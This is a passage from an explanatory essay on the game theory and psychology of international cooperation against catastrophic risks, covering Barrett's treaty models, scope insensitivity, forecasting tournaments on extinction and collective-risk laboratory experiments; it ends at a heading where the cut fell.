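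The catastrophe has to be bad enough for countries to cooperate. In one of Barrett's examples, with twenty countries and rising costs, avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50. But the countries can coordinate to avoid it only if it would cost each of them at least 420.5. Cooperation fails completely between those figures, although every country would be better off if it succeeded. The loss from extinction is presumably well above the higher figure, if governments count it in full.

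Real thresholds are also uncertain. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) cites an estimate that the critical level of carbon dioxide for the polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million. With a range that wide, one more country limiting its emissions lowers the odds of disaster but does not decide whether it happens.

The effect of an uncertain threshold depends on the number of states. Suppose the threshold for ten states is equally likely to be any number from one to ten. Each additional state that restrains itself then cuts the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth 4 to every state. With the ordinary benefit of 1, a state gains 5 from restraint and gives up 3.5, so it restrains itself whatever the others do. But with a hundred states and a threshold equally likely to be any number from one to a hundred,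 each state's restraint cuts the chance by only one point, worth 0.4. The state then gains 1.4 and still gives up 3.5, so the original dilemma returns. Barrett's general finding is that uncertain thresholds make cooperation more urgent but no easier.

Better science could help, but only if it is precise enough. Suppose researchers narrow the hundred-state threshold to a range that ends at one hundred, with every number in it equally likely. If the range contains fifteen numbers, a state that leaves a treaty of all one hundred adds a one-in-fifteen chance of disaster. Its expected loss is about 2.7, more than the 2.5 it saves by leaving, so it stays. If the range contains twenty numbers, the expected loss is only 2, so it leaves. In another paper, Barrett and Dannenberg call the boundary between these two cases a "dividing line". In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention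 of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) found in the laboratory that a warning with a narrow range helped, though not reliably.

### Where poor judgement enters

The calculations above assume that every government is certain the danger is real. Suppose instead that a government puts the probability at q. In the ten-state case with an uncertain threshold, its own restraint is then worth 1 + 4q, and it restrains itself only if this exceeds 3.5, which requires q to be above 0.625. Restraint is worth 5 to a government that is certain of the danger, but only 3 to one that thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not (q = 0.5), so the second government does not restrain itself.

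If all ten governments are certain of the danger, they all show restraint and the catastrophe cannot happen. If they all put the danger at 50 per cent and act alone, none shows restraint, and catastrophe is certain if the danger is real. A self-enforcing treaty would lower that chance only to 80 per cent, because it would hold only two states. Each government acts sensibly given what it believes. If any of them is making a mistake, it is doubting a danger for which the evidence is strong. But even accurate beliefs do not guarantee a good result. *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe* (Barrett, 2016) describes circumstances in which rational players would make a catastrophe certain even though they could have avoided it.

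Doubt does less harm when everyone knows that, if the danger is real, all ten states must show restraint to prevent catastrophe. A state that leaves gains 2.5 and loses 40q on average, so it stays as long as its credence q is above one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. But all ten must be above that threshold. If nine governments are certain of the danger and the tenth puts it at 5 per cent, the tenth leaves and, if the danger is real, everyone suffers the catastrophe. The outcome depends on the most dismissive government, much as it depended on the worst of the ten leaders in the earlier example.

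A large enough loss could lead a government to restrain even under the uncertain threshold. If it valued the loss at 40,000 instead of 40, it would restrain at any credence above about 0.06 per cent, whatever the others did. Barrett draws a similar conclusion from the work of the economist Martin Weitzman. If there were no limit to how bad a catastrophe could be, every country would want to put its economy on a war footing against it without waiting for the rest. Barrett does not assume an unlimited loss, and cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that it would make the value of a life infinite, which is not how people behave.

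Game theory thus gives more reason for hope about extinction than about moderate warming, provided that governments believe in the danger and count the whole loss. They may not count it all, because much of it would fall on people not yet born. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (Maggi and Staiger, 2022) adds this problem to a model of climate catastrophe, in which countries affect one another and each generation also affects the next. In the ten-state example, a government that counted only half the loss of 40 would not restrain itself under the uncertain threshold even if it were certain of the danger, since 1 + 2 is less than 3.5.

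### Repetition and its limits

States deal with one another year after year, so a state that cheats today may suffer for it tomorrow. Whether this deters it depends on how much it cares about the future. Let a payoff next year be worth δ times the same payoff now, where δ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Call the yearly payoff from mutual cooperation R, the payoff from cheating while the others cooperate T, and the payoff when nobody cooperates P. If one act of cheating ends cooperation for good, a state compares

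- cooperating every year, worth R / (1 − δ), with
- cheating now, worth T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P). In the ten-state example without a catastrophe, T is 9, R is 6.5 and P is 0, so δ must be at least 2.5 / 9, or about 0.28. A government that values next year's payoff at a third of this year's meets this condition. By this calculation, all ten states can cooperate indefinitely, whereas only four would join a treaty in a single round.

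The result relies on a severe threat. After one state cheats, the other nine are supposed to give up restraint permanently and get 0 each, although they could continue without the cheat and get 5.5 each. They would do better to relent, so a state that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat. Barrett therefore argues that repetition does not solve the problem if the parties can renegotiate. Cheating must also be detected soon enough. If detection takes m years, the condition in this example becomes δ^m ≥ 0.28. A government with a δ of 0.7 is deterred if inspectors would catch it within three years, but not if they would need four.

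Repetition helps least when a single defection can end the game. A state might secretly build a weapon, or an AI system, that leaves its rivals unable to retaliate. Suppose cheating has a 50 per cent chance of securing the payoff of 9 for ever, and otherwise brings the usual punishment. The cheater's average payoff in later years is then 4.5 instead of 0, and the δ required for cooperation rises from 0.28 to 0.56. If the chance of securing the permanent payoff is above about 72 per cent, the required δ exceeds 1, so no amount of patience can sustain cooperation.

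When the risk is existential, defection might kill everyone, including the people of the state that defects. A government that understood this would have a stronger reason not to defect than any threat of retaliation could give it. But a government that misjudged the risk, unlike states in an ordinary repeated game, could not return to cooperation afterwards.

Fatalism also weakens cooperation. A government that thinks the world has only a 30 per cent chance of surviving each year, whatever it does, has to multiply its discount factor by 0.3. Even a δ of 0.9 falls to 0.27, just too low to sustain cooperation in the ten-state example. Few governments are that pessimistic, but milder pessimism also lowers the discount factor.

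### What the models leave out

These models treat a state as one decision-maker who weighs national gains against national losses. In practice, restraint often hurts a few groups that have the means to resist it. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* notes that the costs of climate action are concentrated among fossil fuel producers, who either pass them on to consumers or lobby to prevent the policy. A treaty that would benefit a country as a whole can therefore fail in its parliament because the many people who would benefit are poorly organised.

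Restraint can also mean giving up much more than 3.5. Harari told TED that nobody wants to remain behind in "high-risk, high-gain technologies". When all ten must restrain, a government with a credence of 0.5 expects to lose 1 + 20 = 21 by leaving the treaty. It will leave if it expects a new technology to bring it more than that, even though it takes the danger seriously. The company that builds the technology has still less reason to hold back, because it may keep much of the profit while bearing only a small part of the loss. Both problems arise in the competition to develop AI.

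Barrett's model leaves out mistrust, which is its most serious omission when the parties are rivals. It assumes that states comply with the treaties they have joined, on the ground that treaties are binding under international custom. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* quotes him as saying that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute".

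The example with a known threshold shows how much assurance states need. If all ten states must show restraint, doing so is worthwhile for any one of them only if it sees more than a one-in-sixteen chance that the other nine all will. If it judges each of them independently, it must think each at least 74 per cent likely to comply. With a hundred states, the figure is about 97 per cent. Few governments would trust an enemy's word that much, so they would need a way to verify compliance.

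## How badly people and leaders judge large risks

In the treaty models, a government multiplies the size of a loss by its credence q that the danger is real, and acts on the result. Real decision-makers could do this only if their concern grew with the number of lives at stake and their probability estimates were roughly right. Most studies of these abilities test people who have never held office, on harms far smaller than extinction, so they are only a starting point for judging governments.

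### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in March 1989, Exxon expected claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists put a price on such harm by asking people what they would pay to prevent it, a method called contingent valuation. Exxon paid a team at the Research Triangle Institute to test this method. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues told 1,205 shoppers at two Georgia malls that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil. They asked how much each household would pay in higher prices to cover the ponds with nets. The researchers randomly assigned each shopper to read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds.

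The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The differences were not statistically significant. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, or scope neglect. Desvousges recalled in the 2010 edition that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

The study has obvious weaknesses. The researchers discarded 29 per cent of the answers, including refusals to name a figure, zeros that looked like protests and some very large sums. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so a shopper who thought in percentages would have seen little difference between them. The economist Richard Carson, who had helped to value the spill's damage for the state of Alaska, reanalysed the data after trimming the most extreme answers. He found that payments did rise with the share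 of birds saved (Carson 1997, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*).

The amounts people would pay did not rise by much. On Carson's fitted line, a household pays about $47 when the nets save almost none of the population and about $64 when they save 2 per cent, which is roughly a third more money for a hundred times as many birds. Carson also reanalysed results from two other researchers, who gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. Without the two largest answers, the mean rose from $54 for 2,000 birds to $88 for 200,000. Carson points out that economic theory predicts only that people will pay more for more of a good, not how much more, since each extra bird may matter less to a household than the one before. This defence works less well for human lives, because few people would say that the second million deaths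 in a war matter less than the first.

Carson counted more than thirty tests comparable to the bird study and argued that careful surveys can usually avoid the problem. Later work has been mixed. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians about preventing Arctic oil spills of four sizes, and their main analysis was ambiguous about whether answers varied with the size of the spill. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the bird study, said in the foreword to its 2010 edition that people respond more to scale when they can compare several levels of damage, as they do with goods when shopping. The people surveyed in Georgia saw only one number. On balance, weak sensitivity to scale is common when people judge a single large number alone, but total indifference is not a fixed trait.

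A common explanation is that people judge by their feelings, which a picture or a story can arouse but a larger number hardly changes. According to *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, this is why people often give more to one named victim than to many anonymous ones. If so, a president told that a war would kill two billion people may be little more alarmed than one told it would kill 200 million.

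### What people think about extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a test of whether people see extinction as different in kind from other disasters. In an adapted version, outcome A is no catastrophe, B kills 80 per cent of humanity and C kills everyone. Most people rank A as best and C as worst. The test is whether they think the difference between A and B is greater than the difference between B and C. With eight billion people alive, B would kill 6.4 billion and C would kill 1.6 billion more. People who count only these deaths will think the first difference is greater, but those who also count the future generations that survivors could have produced may think the second is far greater, as Parfit did.

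Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the British and American public and Oxford students the question. In other versions, the victims were zebras, the catastrophe sterilized people instead of killing them, a short text reminded participants of the long-term consequences, or humanity would have a long and very happy future if anyone survived. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought the second difference was greater, counting only those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

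| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not tested |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | not tested |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 |

The main pattern replicated in every group, except that the sterility version did not differ significantly from the plain question in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues also asked a small group who considered existential risk their most important cause, and 86 per cent of them thought the second difference was greater without any prompt.

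The majority's answer follows from a view about whose lives count, so it would be wrong to call it a mistake. But a few sentences about the long term raised the British share from 23 to 50 per cent, so many people probably had not considered it before, although some may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

Most people think extinction would be bad and want governments to prevent it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about two thirds of their American participants and 70 per cent of their Chinese ones called it bad. Most people don't dismiss the danger either. The median American participant put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent. These figures depend heavily on how the question is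 worded, since in an earlier study only 3 per cent of people expected extinction within a hundred years.

People can want governments to reduce the risk of human extinction without wanting it put ahead of other issues. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, 63 per cent agreed. When they asked another American sample to rank it among eight issues, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The first group also said that extinction would have to be 30 per cent likely to deserve top priority, six times their own median estimate. Dividing a budget is more like ranking issues than judging one alone, so a poll that asks only about extinction will overstate the pressure on politicians.

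Better reasoning about numbers did not change these priorities. In one experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a threat to a city of a million people, to make clear how much larger extinction would be. The probability of extinction they required to make prevention the top priority fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they favoured prevention over other spending no more than the control group did. In another experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the risk fell from 12 to 5 per cent. People's preferences may rest on something the questions did not measure, such as a sense of duty to those who are suffering now.

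### Biases and their replications

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute on the dangers of advanced AI, collected many laboratory findings on biases that might distort people's views of catastrophe. The most relevant is availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky (2008), *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, illustrates it mainly with flooding. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when the state subsidises it heavily, and they seem to prepare only for losses as large as those from the worst flood they remember. No one can remember an example of human extinction. Yudkowsky also suspected that extinction triggers a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that humanity may not deserve to survive.

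His list also includes overconfidence, hindsight bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes, and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Several of these effects are robust. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues reported the results of Many Labs, a project that retested thirteen psychological findings on more than 6,000 people. Anchoring replicated strongly, and so did framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four studies of charity with 1,403 Americans and again found that people favour their own group and prefer to spread their gifts over several projects. Favouring one's own group matters for global risks because much of the benefit of any country's restraint goes to foreigners.

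But a replication confirms an effect only in the original task. It doesn't show whether anchoring or availability changes a cabinet's estimate of nuclear risk, or in which direction. Memorable disasters can make people overestimate a danger, and a lack of them can make people underestimate one. Yudkowsky warned against using his list of biases to dismiss opponents, since a biased person may still be right about the facts.

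### Politicians, hawks and folly

Leaders might judge better than the public because they have advisers, experience and strong reasons to get things right. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on standard decision tasks. In the usual framing task, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the researcher describes the same programmes by how many people will die, most prefer the gamble.

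*Nonrepresentative Representatives* found that politicians were "as or more subject to common choice anomalies" than citizens. Framing strongly affected the politicians' choices, and they were more inclined than citizens to put further money into a failing project and to stick with whatever the researchers presented as existing policy. The politicians made these hypothetical choices alone, without the staff who would normally check their work. The study is therefore evidence against trusting leaders on the grounds that elections select better reasoners, but it provides little evidence about how whole governments decide.

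In "Why Hawks Win" (*Foreign Policy*, 2007), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued that such biases push leaders towards war. People overrate their own strength and their control over events. They blame an opponent's hostile acts on its character while excusing their own as responses to circumstances, and they value a concession less because a rival offers it. They also gamble to avoid a certain loss. Most people would rather take a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 than lose $890 for sure, although the gamble's average loss is $900. A leader who is losing a war faces a similar choice between accepting defeat and fighting on.

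Kahneman and Renshon conceded that hawks are sometimes right, as those who distrusted Hitler were. They also applied laboratory findings to decisions about war without testing whether the findings hold there. The attachment to existing policy that Sheffer and colleagues found could instead favour peace, because peace is the existing policy in most years. That attachment is more worrying once a war or an arms programme has begun, because the habit of persisting with a failing project also favours continuing.

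In *The March of Folly* (1984), the historian Barbara Tuchman defined folly as the pursuit of policies contrary to the interests of the state or group that a government serves. She counted a policy as folly only if it looked harmful to people at the time, a group pursued it beyond the political life of any one ruler, and a workable alternative existed. Her main cases were the Trojans who brought the wooden horse into their city, the Renaissance popes who provoked the Protestant revolt, Britain's loss of its American colonies, and the United States in Vietnam.

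Tuchman's conditions guard against condemning people for failing to foresee what nobody foresaw. But she chose cases that had ended badly, so they cannot show how often governments behave this way or how much the behaviour raises the chance of disaster. Suppose that leaders overrule prominent critics before nine in ten disasters, but also before nine in ten successes. A book about only the disasters would make ignoring critics look fatal, even though it made no difference. In May 1940 Winston Churchill prevailed over his foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, who wanted to explore peace terms. Had Britain lost the war, historians might now cite that refusal as folly. Tuchman's cases do establish that governments can persist for decades in policies that damage them, despite good advice, but learning whether bad decision-making causes bad outcomes also requires studying crises that ended well.

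### Does a better process lead to a better outcome?

The psychologist Irving Janis was known for the idea of groupthink, in which a close-knit group values agreement over a realistic look at its options. He and two colleagues later compared good and bad outcomes systematically in *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987), which examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1945 and 1975.

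The researchers used published histories to count how many of seven faults each decision showed:

1. considering too few alternatives
2. neglecting important objectives
3. failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice
4. searching poorly for information
5. favouring information that supported the preferred choice
6. never reconsidering options rejected early
7. making no detailed plans for carrying out the decision or for setbacks

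Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had affected American interests and the level of international conflict. Decisions with more faults had worse outcomes on both measures, with correlations of about 0.6. That is strong for political history, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only 19 cases. If the crises are treated as a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8.

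David Welch checked the scoring against the best-documented case, the Cuban missile crisis, which Janis had long presented as a model of careful decision-making. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), he argued that new evidence showed the histories behind the scores were incomplete, and he questioned both the criteria and the conclusions. Herek, Janis and Huth rejected his reassessment in the same issue of the journal, in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

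One disputed case out of 19 would not by itself overturn the correlation. Welch's point about sources matters more, because the records of the other crises were thinner. Historians who know that a crisis ended badly look hard for faults in how leaders handled it, and may overlook the same faults when a crisis ended well. Having separate experts rate the outcomes does not remove this bias if it is already in the histories.

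Later research supports the link but does not settle its cause. In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Schafer and Crichlow looked for the sources of the errors in the 19 crises. They identified several, including leaders who did not encourage impartial discussion, a lack of methodical procedures, and closed minds. For *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (2002), they asked 21 foreign policy experts to rate the outcomes of 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993. The group's structure and handling of information were again associated with how good the outcomes were. The situation itself mattered very little, which is evidence against the idea that hard crises cause both hasty decisions and bad results. But this study, too, based its process scores on written accounts of cases whose endings were known.

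Careful procedure also helps a government pursue whatever goal it has. Good outcomes in these studies included gains for American interests. A government can deliberate well and still join an arms race, as both governments do in the weapons example.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a cleaner test because people must commit to an answer before they know the outcome. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that, on average, they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. From 2011 to 2015, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections, treaties and military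 clashes, usually within a year.

The organisers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and confident errors are penalised most. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by around 10 per cent, and people who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone. The researchers put the best 2 per cent, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own, and most kept their lead in later years.

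This is the best evidence that judgement of world affairs can improve, since it comes from randomised comparisons and real events. But the volunteers had two advantages that anyone judging existential risks lacks. Their questions resolved quickly, so they could learn from their errors, and similar events had usually happened before.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried the method on threats to humanity. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who spent months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent and the median expert put it at 6 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, at about 0.4 per cent against 3 per cent. In a smaller project that the institute published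 in 2024, people worried about AI and people skeptical of the danger studied each other's reasons at length. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 per cent.

Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, the tournament's overall estimates come to about 0.013 and 0.08 per cent a year. Both are below the lower rate in the earlier table on standing risk, but the second is six times the first. Scoring the forecasts can't settle which group is right. If humanity survives, a 1 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a 6 per cent forecast gets 0.0036, which is almost no difference. Telling the two risks apart by experience would take something like a hundred comparable centuries, with one extinction expected at 1 per cent and six at 6 per cent.

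The tournament's short-term questions have not so far shown whose judgement deserves more trust. In 2025 the institute scored forecasts on the questions that had already resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and people who feared extinction more were neither better nor worse than the rest. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. The median superforecaster had expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Both groups therefore have a reason to doubt their timetables for AI, but the error does not establish that AI is more likely to cause extinction, because faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger.

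Governments therefore have to act while careful people disagree by a factor of six or more. They can still choose how many people must agree before anyone acts. Suppose three officials each independently mistake a false warning of attack for a real one a fifth of the time. If any one of them can order a counterattack, the chance of a mistaken one is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 per cent. If all three must agree, it is 0.2^3, or 0.8 per cent, about a sixtieth as high. But if all three rely on the same faulty report, the chance may be 20 per cent under either rule, so requiring more officials to agree adds safety only when they have separate sources of information.

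The safer rule also makes it easier to miss a real attack. If each official misses one a fifth of the time, all three will recognise it only 51 per cent of the time, and a government that fears a surprise attack may not accept that. Unanimity helps precaution when every party must consent before a dangerous project can start, because the most cautious party can stop it. But if a limit also needs everyone's consent, the party that takes the risk least seriously can block it.

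## Experiments and surveys on willingness to cooperate

Governments that disagree about a danger may fail to cooperate for that reason alone. In a laboratory, an experimenter can remove this disagreement by telling all participants the odds of disaster and the cost of preventing it, and then see whether they still fail to cooperate. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game for this purpose, which many later experiments have adapted.

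1. Six anonymous players each receive €40. They cannot talk to one another.
2. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account and then sees what the others gave.
3. If the account holds at least €120 after the last round, all players keep whatever money they have left.
4. If it holds less, they lose what they have left with a probability they have known from the start: 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group. Nobody gets any contributions back.

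An equal share is €2 a round, which leaves each player with €20 at the end. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of loss if the target is missed | Average earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if all pay an equal share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

Only the experiment in the first row tests whether people can avert a disaster that is clearly worth averting. Half the groups failed, although reaching the target was worth five times as much to them as doing nothing. The five that failed had collected about €113 on average. Another €7, little more than a euro each, would have protected the roughly €21 that each player still had. But each player could hope that somebody else would pay the last few euros, and the group had no way to settle who should.

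The players facing a 10 per cent risk were right not to pay for the target. Giving up a share of one's money to remove a risk of losing all of it is worthwhile only if the share is smaller than the probability of the loss, and in this game the share was half. Few proposals for reducing existential risk would cost anyone half their income. By the same rule, the 6 per cent risk of extinction that the median expert gave in the forecasting tournament would justify spending up to 6 per cent of one's money to remove it, even if people stood to lose only money.

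### Inequality and promises

Unlike these players, countries can talk to each other, and they differ in wealth and in how much they have already done. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) added these features to the game, which 240 students in Magdeburg played with a 50 per cent chance of loss. A computer set the contributions for the first three rounds. In some groups it took €2 a round from every player. In others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so when players began choosing their own contributions, the "poor" players had €28 each and the others had €40. In some groups, players could also announce how much they intended to give, after the third and seventh rounds, but the announcements were not binding.

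| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 5 of 10 succeeded | 7 of 10 succeeded |
| Unequal groups | 2 of 10 succeeded | 6 of 10 succeeded |

In the unequal groups, a poor player who gave €2 in each remaining round would end with €14, the same as the average result of giving nothing more and taking the risk. A rich player who did the same would end with €26, compared with an average of €20 from taking the risk. The poor therefore had a reason to contribute only if the rich gave more. In successful groups the rich did so early, giving an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. In a questionnaire after the game, 90 per cent of the poor thought that the rich should give more, but only 62 per cent of the rich did.

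Tavoni and colleagues call the effect of the announcements dramatic. Combining the equal and unequal groups, 13 of 20 succeeded with announcements and 7 of 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine, so the result is encouraging but not firm. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another experiment in which communication improved results, even in groups of mixed cultural background. Communication had no effect on committed free riders, but it helped because the other players kept contributing for longer after their group had fallen behind.

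### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Game theory predicts that a group can cooperate to avoid a loss when its members know the threshold they must reach, but may not when the threshold is uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution.

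When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached the target. Each of the other two failed because one person bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. In the remaining conditions, the threshold could be any number from 100 to 200, and no group bought enough chips to rule out the loss. Sixteen of the 20 groups bought so few that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

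One more contribution barely changed the odds, as in the earlier example of a hundred states. An extra chip within the range cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to its buyer, but €2 to the whole group. The players seem to have understood what the group needed. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed 166 chips on average and pledged a total of 158, but then bought 77.

With these prices, a group can withstand uncertainty about the threshold only if the range is less than about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges on both sides of this limit in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. With a threshold between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping the loss. With a threshold between 140 and 160, every group suffered the loss. The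 two papers give identical results for the conditions they share, so those results probably come from the same groups, not a replication.

A newer experiment, reported by Hurlstone, White and Newell in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, complicates this picture. The researchers recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens to contribute over ten rounds. If the group contributed less than a threshold amount, everyone lost 90 per cent of their remaining tokens. The researchers varied how high the threshold was and how certain it was.

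| Threshold | Share of their tokens players needed to give | Groups that reached the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 100, known | one half | 100 per cent |
| 50 to 150 | one half on average | 80 per cent |
| 150, known | three quarters | 64 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | three quarters on average | 28 per cent |

Uncertainty did not significantly reduce contributions when the threshold was low, contrary to most earlier work. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is most likely because earlier ten-round games used a wider range of possible thresholds. More than a third of groups missed the high threshold even though they knew exactly where it was. Groups can therefore fail to cooperate because of cost alone, and the same could happen with any agreement that would require states to give up most of what they hope to gain from a technology.

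In two further conditions, groups started with the range of 50 to 150 and learned halfway through that the threshold was close to 150. After five rounds of aiming too low, they raised their contributions sharply, but only 28 per cent of groups reached 150 after a vague warning and 36 per cent after a precise one.

### Do small disasters prepare people for a large one?

One view is that only a catastrophe will make governments cooperate. A milder version is that repeated small disasters will teach them to prevent the final one. In early 2023, Milinski and the economist Stefania Innocenti of the University of Oxford tested a similar idea with 540 students in Nottingham. Their paper, *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, uses the original game, in pounds and with a 90 per cent chance of final loss. Some groups also had to reach a fifth of the target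 by round 2, two fifths by round 4, and so on. In one version, every member lost £1 each time the group missed an interim target. In the other, the losses grew from £1 to £4, £8 and £16.

Meeting the interim targets cost nothing extra, since the group needed the money for the final target anyway. Yet only 9 of 30 groups met all four in the first version, and 12 of 30 did in the second. Contributions rose ahead of some deadlines and fell afterwards. About the same share of groups reached the final target as in a control condition with no interim losses. With only 30 groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Still, if small losses taught people to cooperate as reliably as the hopeful view requires, the effect should have been visible.

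Milinski and Innocenti blame free riders. About 35 per cent of players gave less than an equal share of £20. First-round contributions were a good predictor of total contributions, and losses did not make the free riders more generous. Other players usually covered the shortfall, because paying extra was better than losing everything. One group with four free riders survived because one player gave the whole £40 and another £28. The paper calls the free riders "extortioners" and concludes that people like them are in effect enforcing climate change. This conclusion goes too far, because the paper applies the label after the game to anyone who gave under £20, whatever their reason. A laboratory game also cannot show why a country builds a coal plant.

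### Binding votes

If a stubborn minority causes the trouble, a majority might restrain it by voting. Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using a game in which selfish players harm those who come later. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. The pool refills for the next five players if the group takes no more than 50 in total; otherwise, all later groups get nothing. After each group there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones, so a purely selfish player should take all 20.

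Most people (68 per cent) were not selfish and took 10 units or fewer. Even so, only four of the 18 pools that had a second group survived the first group, and none lasted to the fourth. The researchers then had members vote on how much each person should take, and gave everyone the median of the five votes. With voting, all 20 pools lasted until their games ended.

Voting worked mainly because it let the median member's choice decide the outcome, whereas without a vote one greedy member could usually ruin a group. If 68 per cent of people are cooperative and groups of five form at random, all five members are cooperative in only about 15 per cent of groups, but at least three are in about 81 per cent. The vote also reassured people who feared that others would cheat, and the share of cooperative choices rose to 88 per cent.

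Most of the benefit of voting disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five members and left the other two free to take what they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated longer games by sampling at random from the choices people had made. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of pools survived when the vote bound all five members, compared with 1.5 per cent when it bound three.

This experiment supports Harari's case for an authority that can force through difficult decisions. It also shows that a majority of ordinary people may use such an authority well, even for the benefit of strangers who can do nothing in return. But the computer enforced the vote, and nothing comparable would make an outvoted nuclear power obey. National governments can enforce votes on their own citizens, so the result applies better to a country protecting its own future than to relations between countries.

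### Representatives who answer to voters

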